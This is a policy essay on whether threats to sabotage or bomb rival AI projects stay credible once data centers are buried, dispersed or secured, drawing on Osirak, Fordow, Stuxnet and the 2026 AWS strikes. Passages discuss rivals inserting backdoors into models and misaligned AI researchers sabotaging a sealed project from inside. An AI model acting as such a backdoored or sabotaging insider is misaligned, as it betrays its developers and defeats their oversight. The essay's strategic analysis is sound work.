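Leuna is probably the best historical guide to the functional defeat of a large data center. Repairs to the plant took days or weeks, so the Allies had to return every two or three weeks on average to keep it closed. The tonnage they dropped is no longer very relevant, because only about a fifth of American bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their aim point, and a few guided missiles could now do as much damage as hundreds of bombers did. But an attacker would still have to return whenever the victim finished its repairs.

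### Iraq after Osirak

Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor near Baghdad, to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had surrounded the reactor with anti-aircraft guns and missiles but had not buried it. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, destroyed it with 2,000-pound bombs before it had started up.

The attack destroyed the Osiraq reactor, but scholars disagree about whether it slowed Iraq's progress toward a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. USC Dornsife notes that France had also promised to shut the reactor down if it detected weapons work.

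Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq had only a disorganized interest in nuclear weapons beforehand, and the raid provoked it into starting a secret program. But losing the reactor also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, uranium enrichment. Despite gross inefficiency, the program brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon within ten years. Its size surprised the United Nations inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion article in The American Conservative.

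*The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, takes a more favorable view. It argues that the attacks on Osirak in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007 delayed both countries' programs for much longer than rebuilding would have taken. Iraq never got a bomb, but Farley says in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the Gulf War effectively ended its program, so the 1981 raid doesn't fully explain that outcome.

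The two sides disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, and archival evidence is unlikely to settle that. The raid probably delayed an Iraqi bomb if Iraq would have pursued one anyway, but it made things worse if the program would have continued to drift. Either way, the raid led Iraq to replace a visible reactor with a secret program that outsiders badly underestimated. A strike on a few large AI campuses could similarly push the surviving work to smaller sites that rivals have not found.

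### Fordow and Natanz, June 2025

INSS also observed that Israel's enemies had learned from these raids and built harder targets. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, 80 to 90 meters deep according to CISAC's *The US Strike on Iran’s Nuclear Sites*. Centrifuges there spun uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. A larger plant at Natanz was also underground, but much closer to the surface.

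Israel began attacking Iran on June 13, 2025. At Natanz, it badly damaged an electrical substation and a small pilot plant, both above ground, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, thought the sudden loss of power had probably damaged the centrifuges in the underground hall. Centrifuges spin so fast that a power failure can wreck them. Most AI chips would survive a power failure, so the same attack on a data center would do less lasting harm.

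The United States joined the attack on June 22, with more than 125 aircraft. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at a site in Isfahan, according to PIR Center's *US Strikes on Iran* (2025). At least two of the bombs hit Natanz, so Fordow received up to 12.

A single GBU-57 probably could not have reached Fordow's halls through solid rock, so the Americans aimed at its two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered the shafts with concrete a few days before the strike. According to FDD (2025), General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, said the concrete had not made the bombs less effective. American analysts had been studying Fordow since 2009, and their agency had helped develop the bomb with Fordow in mind.

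The attack on Fordow supports the view that openings are the weak point of a buried site, and a gigawatt data center would need far larger ones to get rid of its heat. The attack also took considerable effort. The attackers had 16 years to study the plant, and they used most of their known stock of GBU-57 bombs on two sites.

#### How much damage did the bombs do?

President Trump said that the bombs had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Caine said at the time that the assessment was not finished and declined to give an opinion, according to European Security & Defence (2025). A leaked early report from the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by a few months. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years, but The Washington Times (2025) reported a week later that officials were still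 waiting for the formal damage assessment.

Outside observers had little evidence to work from. Satellite images of Fordow showed craters and what might be collapsed tunnel entrances, but Fortune (2025) reported no visible evidence of damage to the underground halls. The IAEA believed that centrifuges at both plants had suffered significant damage, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that analyzes satellite images of nuclear sites, judged that the underground plant at Natanz was probably destroyed.

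The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed a month later that the damage was serious and said that enrichment had stopped. According to MyBaseGuide, he added that Iran would not give up enrichment, because it had become "a question of national pride". Iran had some reason to exaggerate the damage, since it was less likely to be bombed again if it seemed beaten. But nobody produced evidence that either plant was still working, so the attack very probably stopped enrichment at both. People disagreed more about how soon Iran could start again.

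An attacker trying to disable a buried AI project would face the same uncertainty. After the raid, it would have to use images of the surface damage to decide whether to strike again.

#### Where did the uranium go?

Before the attacks, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. If enriched to 90 percent, it would be enough for about ten bombs. Iranian officials said they had broken the IAEA's seals and moved the uranium to an undisclosed location. Vice President JD Vance admitted the United States did not know whether the strikes had destroyed it, and said the aim had been to "bury" it.

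The centrifuges had taken years to enrich the uranium, and Iran had enough warning to move it to safety if it chose to. An AI developer could save its model's weights far more easily, without using a truck that a satellite might see. But the model would still need many chips to do research, whereas 400 kilograms of uranium can become bombs with only a small enrichment plant.

Iran was also digging a complex under a mountain near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security saw no damage there after the June attacks, and later satellite images showed that the work had continued.

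At the end of February 2026, about eight months after the American raid, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran again. The raid had closed Iran's main enrichment plants but had not ended the conflict over them. Iran had responded in June 2025 by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. This time it attacked several Gulf states that hosted American forces, and the attacks also damaged data centers.

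### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, March 2026

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, divides its service in each country or region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. If a fire or power failure stops one zone, the others should keep working. AWS had three zones in the UAE and three sites in Bahrain. They were spread over fairly short distances to guard against accidents, and the buildings had no special protection against missiles or drones.

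On March 1, 2026, objects hit one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department turned off the main power and the backup generators, according to an AWS statement quoted by 404 Media. The next day, in a statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another had landed close enough to a Bahrain facility to damage it.

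*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that customers lost banking, payment, ride-sharing, food-delivery and other services. Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again on March 23, and the loss of a second zone there in April took the whole region offline. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, an Iranian cruise-missile attack hit Bahrain months into the war, and Iranian state media then claimed that the data center there had been "destroyed".

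#### How long did recovery take?

Amazon's recovery estimates steadily worsened. At first it was only waiting for permission to turn the power back on. By March 3 it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Amazon later expected repairs to take months.

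On September 15, six and a half months after the first attack, AWS announced that some customer data was permanently lost, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS could not recover anything that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region, where the damage had exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. In the UAE, it had stopped trying to recover data from one zone but was still working on the other two. It promised more news about the UAE in the coming months and about Bahrain in early 2027.

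This is slow compared with the construction of Colossus 2, where the first 239 MW were running in less than eight months. But AWS was repairing buildings in a war zone, where more attacks were possible, and it had plenty of capacity elsewhere. A government that put its AI project first would probably move faster. Amazon's experience is better evidence that damage to power systems and water damage from fire suppression can be much more serious than they first appear.

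#### What did the customers do?

Most customers recovered well before Amazon did. AWS began telling them in early March to restore backups in other regions and redirect traffic there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). By September most had re-established their operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. The customers who lost data permanently had kept their only copy in the places that were hit.

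Using several zones in the same small country gave some protection against the first drones but too little against repeated attacks, while copies in another part of the world were safe. Such distant copies would save a frontier project's model and data, but not its computing capacity.

It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit these buildings on March 1. Tom's Hardware said that month that it could not tell whether Iran had aimed at AWS, but Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, describes the strikes as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers. She points out that Iran was soon threatening data centers openly, when its Revolutionary Guards published a list of dozens more facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

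In response, the UAE considered air defenses, dispersal and partial burial for its planned AI campus. The attacks may also have made the campus harder to sell. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of its capacity but had not signed a lease as of September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported. The war can explain only part of the delay, since the project had been public for nine months before the first drone attack.

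### How far do these cases apply to AI?

An AI project partly resembles both the German aircraft factories and Leuna. Agents and small experiments can be moved to scattered racks, much as Germany moved the production of wings and tail sections into the woods. A single giant training campus is more like Leuna, because its parts depend on one another and its owner can't quickly divide it up. Germany also had to disperse production while under attack, and a state that had already linked a few dozen campuses in peacetime would avoid most of that disruption.

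In other respects AI would recover less easily than the aircraft industry did. German workers could dig heavy machine tools out of the rubble and reuse them, but fire or water would probably ruin servers. Germany also had at least twice the aircraft factory capacity it was using, while AI data centers have much less spare capacity.

The attacks on Iraq and Iran are closer to a maiming attack in purpose, but nuclear programs move slowly. Iraq needed ten years to approach a bomb after Osirak, and people disagreed over whether Iran had lost a few months or two years. If an intelligence recursion takes only months, even the shortest of these delays could decide who finishes first. But the delay could also matter very little if the victim's weights survive and its rival is not far enough ahead to use the time.

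These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only programs that were attacked, where deterrence had already failed or nobody had tried it. They can show how well programs survive, but not how many governments gave up a project because they expected an attack, which is what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

The largest difference is that none of the attacked countries had nuclear weapons. Iran damaged an American company's property in the Gulf without striking the United States itself. The Allies could bomb Leuna 22 times because they were already fighting a total war against Germany, and Germany could not make them stop. An attacker would have to bomb a nuclear power every few weeks to keep a campus in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia closed by the same method.

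## Can sabotage and cyberattack get around concrete and distance?

A state that can disable a nuclear power's data centers from the inside does not have to keep bombing them. This is the best reply MAIM's proponents have to physical protection, because sabotage and cyberattack, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, do not depend on explosives. Even in a data center buried under rock, an employee can tamper with training data, and malicious software can reach the chips or the power and cooling equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to prepare such attacks routinely, since intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and get ready to disrupt their technology as part of their everyday work.

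Burying a data center does not prevent the theft of its models. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter who defended MAIM under their article suggested that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. It would be a mild one, since the victim's project keeps running. Delaney notes that China may have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

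### Going back to a saved state

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would probably notice interference long before the run was complete. They also save the run at intervals, so after an attack they can return to the last good version, even if they did not notice the damage at once.

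An attack therefore costs the developer the work done since the sabotage began, plus the time needed to find the cause and restart. If each successful attack costs L days, and one comes every s days, the run makes progress for a fraction of the time equal to

1 − L ÷ s.

How much a saboteur can achieve depends mostly on how long the sabotage stays hidden. If one attack succeeds each month and the developer loses three days each time, it still works at 90 percent of its normal pace, but if it loses three weeks each time, it works at 30 percent.

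Finding the last good state need not take long. A developer with 100 daily copies could test the middle one, discard half the range, and repeat. Seven tests would be enough if there is a reliable way to detect the damage. But restoring an earlier copy does not help if the tampered data or software that caused the damage is still in place, because it would spoil the run again.

An attacker who sabotages a model must trade effect against secrecy, because damage large enough to matter will usually show up in the developer's measurements. But this applies only to what the developer measures. A backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only in particular circumstances, could leave the model's ordinary performance unchanged.

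Delaney points out that China might insert backdoors into American models, or simply claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust its models with sensitive military work, which would make dominance much harder to achieve. Saved states would help little if nobody could tell which were clean. This seems to be the most promising form of sabotage against a well-protected project, and a false claim would take almost no resources. Such claims would be less effective, though, if rivals made them about every model. A government that expected to be overtaken might also use a suspect model anyway.

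### What did Stuxnet achieve?

Stuxnet is the best-known test of whether a cyberattack can reach a protected site. Its target was almost certainly the underground plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. The worm took over the devices that set the speed of the centrifuges' motors. With the warning systems switched off, it sped the centrifuges up enough that they could fly apart, waited about 27 days, and then slowed them down.

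Abecassis writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security provide a way to check this. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 at its peak, so the share was

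1,000 ÷ 8,692 ≈ 11.5 percent.

The same researchers later estimated 1,000 out of 9,000, or 11 percent, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

Both figures are shares of the whole plant, and Stuxnet may not have reached all of it. Iran had installed the centrifuges in modules of 2,952, and most of the visible problems were in one module. If all the broken centrifuges were there, the worm destroyed about a third of that module. Iran also disconnected 11 of the module's 18 groups of centrifuges. Abecassis's figure is a fair measure of the damage to the whole plant, but it may greatly understate the damage in the parts Stuxnet reached.

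Stuxnet may also have done less than this. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the motor controllers the worm was written to attack. Iran's centrifuges broke anyway at a rate of up to 10 percent a year, so 1,000 failures is about 14 months of normal breakage happening at once. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, lists poor manufacturing and a shortage of good parts as other possible causes. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of the worm's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive".

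Natanz produced more enriched uranium in the months when its centrifuges were failing than it had before, though perhaps less than Iran had planned. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka thinks Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), she reasons that the worm exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden and may have led Iran to improve its security.

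The attackers' caution may explain some of the limited damage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that an earlier version of the worm interfered with only six of a module's 18 groups of centrifuges, possibly to avoid making the operators suspicious. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an analyst who estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. That included the cost of a working copy of a group of Iranian centrifuges, running on real uranium gas.

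An attacker that didn't mind discovery could use the same effort to do more damage. It would probably have less time, because the victim would see machines failing and could switch off the rest. Abecassis expects this to happen in an attack on AI chips, where operators could stop the spread by turning off the power.

Sabotage does more damage to a state that struggles to replace what it loses. Iran Times reported the institute's estimate that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had already installed about 9,000 and broken another 1,000 in routine operation, which left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing 1,000 lost to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve. China would be in a similar position if sabotage ruined its best chips, while the United States could replace its own more easily.

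Natanz also suffered cruder sabotage. An explosion and blackout hit the site in April 2021, and The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) suggests that the attackers may have needed only to cut the power. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) reports that the attack affected half of the groups of two centrifuge types, and that Iran had probably replaced the broken machines by the end of the year. Iran still built up the stock of highly enriched uranium that it held before the 2025 attacks.

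The political scientist Jon Lindsay concludes from Stuxnet that cyberattack is harder, and defense more feasible, than most people think. He also argues that states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence makes open force too dangerous. Two nuclear powers competing over AI would be in that situation. If he is right, the United States and China would have good reason to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI projects, but shouldn't expect decisive results.

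### Why a buried project still needs the outside world

Saboteurs got into an underground plant at Natanz more than once, which helps the proponents in one respect. Albright and colleagues think that Stuxnet arrived on a removable drive, which an employee may have carried in after the worm infected his computer. The plant's designers also needed foreign equipment. Stuxnet attacked a type of controller that Iran had bought from the German company Siemens, and after Siemens stopped selling it, Iran could get more only by smuggling. A foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged some Turkish parts at a smaller plant on the same site.

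A buried AI project would still need a lot from outside. Chips become outdated within a few years, so to stay at the frontier the project would have to keep bringing in new ones, along with memory, network equipment and parts for the cooling plant. Its software includes code by many outside programmers and needs regular updates. Researchers and technicians go home at night, where a foreign government can bribe or threaten them. An attacker could use any of these deliveries, updates or people to sabotage the project from inside.

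The project could disconnect its computers from every outside network, inspect each delivery and keep large stocks of parts. These measures make sabotage harder but slow the work. A disconnected site cannot serve customers or train a model jointly with other sites, and its researchers have to work on site. A state preparing for a short intelligence recursion might accept these limits, because it could bring in what it needed beforehand and then seal the site for a few months. A state planning for years of research would find isolation much harder.

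*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats covert and overt sabotage as separate unsolved problems, and mentions a bunker only as a possible answer to the overt kind. It also lists misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from their developers', as a form of insider threat. A recursion would make this threat much larger, because a site with 100,000 artificial researchers would have 100,000 new insiders. If a rival had tampered with their training, they could sabotage the project from inside even if the site were sealed.

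### Is a dispersed project easier to sabotage?

Dispersal gives a hacker or spy more ways in, since there are more buildings, staff and links to protect. Suppose that a rival has a 2 percent chance of getting into any one site, and that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Its chance of getting into at least one of N sites is

1 − 0.98ᴺ,

or about 10 percent for five sites and 64 percent for 50.

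Spreading a project across many sites makes its secrets easier to steal but its work harder to stop. If every site holds a full copy of the model, a thief needs to get into only one. A saboteur who gets into one of 50 equal sites can disable just 2 percent of the computing. Dispersal therefore suits a state that worries more about MAIM than about theft.

The sites may not be independent, however. If they all run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into every site at once, and 50 sites would be little safer than one. Abecassis argues that distributed chips are often of different types and run by different organizations, so an attack is unlikely to spread to all of them. China's mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, normally a nuisance, might protect it somewhat.

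Decentralized training adds another shared weakness because every site contributes to the same weights. An attacker who controls one site could send bad updates that harm the whole model. The operators can compare updates and reject suspicious ones, but this may be harder than coping with the failed chips and lost sites in Google's experiments, because an attacker can make bad updates look normal.

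An attacker's best targets in a dispersed project are whatever the sites have in common, such as their software, the people who control it and the training data. A project that ran independent experiments at each site, on varied hardware, would have fewer shared targets. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could completely prevent AI development, partly because developers can move training to another facility.

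### What happened in tabletop exercises?

No one has publicly tested a sabotage campaign against a frontier AI project, so some researchers have looked at tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and AI companies. Abecassis writes that in two such exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattack or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he calls this "obviously a limited sample".

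*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Players who had built up stronger cyber forces mostly used them to steal AI secrets rather than to do damage. They sometimes succeeded even when opposing AI companies and governments had pooled their defenses. A theft in the last turn could suddenly change the race and often destabilized the game. The facilitators concluded that using cyber power late in the game made a globally bad outcome more likely.

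Players readily turn to cyberattack in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether the result is stable. Covert sabotage throughout the game may let both sides adjust to a slower pace, whereas a sudden theft near the end leaves no time to adjust. Neither account is good evidence of how well sabotage would work, because the rules or the facilitators decide whether an attack succeeds. The exercises are better evidence of what people choose to do when they believe sabotage might work.

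### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

AI systems that are good at finding software flaws could make a cyberattack more or less likely to succeed, because attackers can use them to search for a way in and developers can use them to find and repair flaws first. Unlike most other defenders, a frontier developer can use its newest model before anyone else gets it, unless a rival has already stolen a copy.

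The country that leads in AI may not lead in cyber operations. Facilitators of the Intelligence Rising games found it surprisingly common, late in the game, for one side to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. Wildeford and Delaney thought that large advances in AI-assisted attack or defense could change how easily China might steal an American model.

In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of Congress played the American government during a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how an AI agent, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government as it prepared attacks on American transport networks. The exercise is evidence that an AI system can play a hostile government in a game, but it did not measure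 whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and its targets were not AI projects.

The answer probably depends on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities AI finds. A developer can update its own training software within hours, but the controllers in a substation or cooling plant may stay in service for many years, and updating them can require shutting down the data center. AI might therefore make a project's weights safer while leaving its utilities exposed. It would do little to stop an employee willing to help a foreign government. The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether sabotage and cyberattack are becoming more or less effective.

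### The security that MAIM would have to do without

If defense does gain, MAIM has a problem with cybersecurity much like its problem with bunkers. Delaney concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5". That level, the highest of five for protecting AI models, is meant to withstand the most capable states. Leaving projects below it would let rivals see what is going on and make their cyberattacks more effective, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles.

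But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which requires strong security. The two aims are compatible only if a developer can keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining vulnerable to great powers. That may be possible today, since governments have far greater resources than criminal groups. It will become harder if AI tools give smaller groups abilities that only states now have. A stolen model could also be stolen again if the thief's computers are poorly secured.

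A project left open to sabotage by China is also open to sabotage by Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to carry out maiming attacks, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If a developer accepted weak security to preserve stability with one rival, another could wreck its project.

A state could guard its model weights as tightly as possible but keep its power and cooling equipment where a rival could disable it. This would reduce theft without making the project impossible to stop. However, the rival would see much less of the project and might not know when to act. Inspections could replace some of the information it had gained by spying. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted data-center inspections, which they hope could eventually supplement espionage and sabotage.

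MAIM's defenders have not had to face this choice yet. The reader who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article listed heavily secured projects among the changes that could end mutual vulnerability, but did not think this was a pressing issue under "the current regime of terrible security". Companies have strong reasons to improve their security, since a competitor can use a stolen model as easily as a foreign army can. A government that wanted to preserve MAIM would have to persuade its own companies to remain vulnerable to foreign spies and justify that to voters.

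## Do hardening and dispersal make the threat incredible or the war larger?

If companies secure their systems and their government buries some data centers and spreads out the rest, a small attack is unlikely to stop the project. A rival that was relying on such an attack must either drop the threat or plan a larger attack, which would be more likely to start a war.

Most critics of MAIM expect hardening and dispersal to weaken the threat. Its proponents have written more about what a worried state might do instead. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and ignores both milder sabotage and requests to negotiate, other states could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They also think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war (a war begun to stop a rival from growing stronger) if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing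 their models.

### When is an attack worth the retaliation?

A simple model shows when to expect each outcome. Let B be the harm that a threatened state would avert by stopping its rival's project, p the chance that its attack succeeds, and C the cost it expects to suffer from retaliation. The attack is worth making, and so worth threatening, if

p × B > C.

The table compares an attack on five exposed sites with one on 50 protected sites. All the numbers are illustrative. Retaliation is worse for the attacker in the second case because the attack takes many more weapons (400 instead of 30 in the earlier example), and the victim is more likely to see that as the start of a general war.

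| | Five exposed sites | Fifty protected sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected cost of retaliation (C) | 60 | 120 |
| p × B if B = 100 | 90, so the threat is credible | 60, so it is not |
| p × B if B = 1,000 | 900, so the threat is credible | 600, so it is still credible |

An attack breaks even when B, the harm at stake, is about 67 (60 ÷ 0.9) if the sites are exposed, or 200 (120 ÷ 0.6) if they are protected. If B is between 67 and 200, protection removes the threat. If B is above 200, the state attacks anyway and hits 50 sites instead of five.

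The more likely outcome depends on how dangerous a rival's superintelligence would be. MAIM's proponents believe it would threaten other states' survival, which makes B very high. On their assumptions, protection should worry them mainly because it leads to a larger war. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, without giving anyone total dominance. If he is right, B is modest, and protection is more likely to make the threat lose credibility.

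High stakes also favor the larger of two attacks. Suppose that adding power plants to the target list would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 but increase the harm from retaliation by 150. Adding them is worthwhile if 0.2 × B is more than 150, so B must be above 750. A state that put B at 100 would not attack at all, while one that put it at 1,000 would choose the larger attack.

The target does not know how its rival sees the stakes. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the rival puts B at 100 and a 30 percent chance that the rival puts it at 1,000. With exposed sites, the rival would attack in either case, and the project would have a 90 percent chance of being lost. With protected sites, the rival would attack only if it put B at 1,000, and the chance of losing the project would be

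0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent.

Protection can therefore make the threat less credible and the possible war larger at the same time. In this example, protection makes war less likely if the target has already decided to go ahead. But a government facing a 90 percent chance of failure might never have started the project, and then there would have been no war.

### Would the rival know enough to attack?

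RAND published the first detailed critique of MAIM's credibility in the same month as the proposal. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the whole of *Superintelligence Strategy*, including MAIM. Mazarr summarized their objections a year later, beginning with the objection that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons. Another was that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

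The second objection would apply even if an attacker could reach every target. Let q be the attacker's confidence that the project is as dangerous as it fears. The condition becomes

q × p × B > C.

If B is 100 and the attacker is only 50 percent confident, an attack on the five exposed sites is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, which is less than its cost of 60, so doubt alone is enough to remove the threat. If B is 1,000, even the attack on 50 protected sites is worth 300, which is more than its cost of 120. A state that thinks its survival is at stake might therefore attack even when it is unsure. The RAND critics feared something like this when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity.

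Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They have a point, since governments would fear each other's projects even without the MAIM doctrine. But their reply does not make the threat more credible. A state that hides its computing lowers its rivals' confidence, which protects it from cautious rivals but does little to restrain desperate ones.

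The attacker must also decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state moves toward superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Suppose that each month of progress adds 20 to B. Attacking the exposed sites becomes worthwhile after a little over three months, but attacking the protected sites becomes worthwhile only after ten. Protection therefore delays the attack until the project is much further along.

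By then it may be too late to attack. The RAND critics argued that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to prevent the attack. In the model, p would fall to nearly zero soon after B had grown large enough. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to strike early, before it was sure of the danger.

Delaney does not think a threat needs a precise trigger. Nobody has told Russia exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. The comparison supports the idea that a threat can deter without a precise trigger, but shooting down one aircraft is a small act. The larger the threatened response, the harder it is to believe that a government would carry it out over an ambiguous violation.

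### Retaliation as a substitute for concrete

A state can also protect its data centers by raising C, promising to retaliate so severely that no rival would dare to attack them, even if they stand in open fields. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility, because the attacks meant to deter a project can themselves be deterred. They suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its projects, and make it hard for rivals to judge how far its AI has advanced. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

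Such a promise costs far less than a bunker and takes effect sooner. It would also require only a small chance of nuclear retaliation. If nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker 10,000 on the scale used above, the chance of it needed to cancel the expected benefit of an attack is

(p × B) ÷ 10,000.

For an attack on the five exposed sites, that is 0.9 percent if B is 100 and 9 percent if B is 1,000. For the 50 protected sites, it is 6 percent if B is 1,000. Protection and threats therefore reinforce each other, because a less believable threat is enough to defend a target that is harder to destroy.

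Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy, for the claim that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The review's wording was broader. It allowed for a nuclear response in extreme circumstances, which could include major non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure, and left open whether an attack on an AI data center would qualify.

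Hendrycks and Khoja draw the opposite conclusion from the same policy. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear reply. In their view, this shows that a threat like MAIM's can deter without being precise. But if vague American threats protect the grid, they might also protect data centers connected to it, and China might then hesitate to carry out its own threats under MAIM.

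China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, according to Wildeford and Delaney. In his later review, Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. He adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. Dispersal makes this misreading more likely, because an attack on 50 ordinary commercial sites will interrupt many more hospitals, banks and military users than an attack on five specialized campuses.

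Threats of retaliation have their own credibility problem. If China wrecked a cooling plant in an empty part of Texas without killing anyone, an American president would be very reluctant to risk losing New York by answering with nuclear weapons, and China would know this. A threat to retaliate in kind, such as by attacking a Chinese data center, is easier to believe but adds much less to C.

Threats of massive retaliation are also weak against covert sabotage, because the victim needs to know whom to punish. A state could therefore rely on such threats in place of some physical hardening, but it would still need good security against hackers and insiders.

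The expected consequences for an attacker also depend on how other governments see the attack. The RAND critics called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defense. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people now consider training an AI system normal and firing missiles at a data center outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do, since nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, an attacker will face less diplomatic isolation, but the victim may still retaliate.

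The attacker could also be the state that is ahead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans) could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves or deny them to rivals. The debate over MAIM mostly concerns the second motive, with a lagging state attacking the leader. But a leader that already has advanced AI might have a better chance of success and less to fear from retaliation. Lagging states would then also have a strong reason to protect their data centers.

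### From denial to punishment

MIRI's David Abecassis identifies a similar difficulty by considering a state's capability to carry out a threat separately from its will to do so. A state can easily show that it is willing to launch a covert cyberattack, but the attack might only delay a well-protected project. Hundreds of missiles would be more likely to stop the project, but others may doubt that the state would fire them. Protection widens the gap between what a state is clearly willing to do and what would stop the project, because it makes the smaller attacks less effective.

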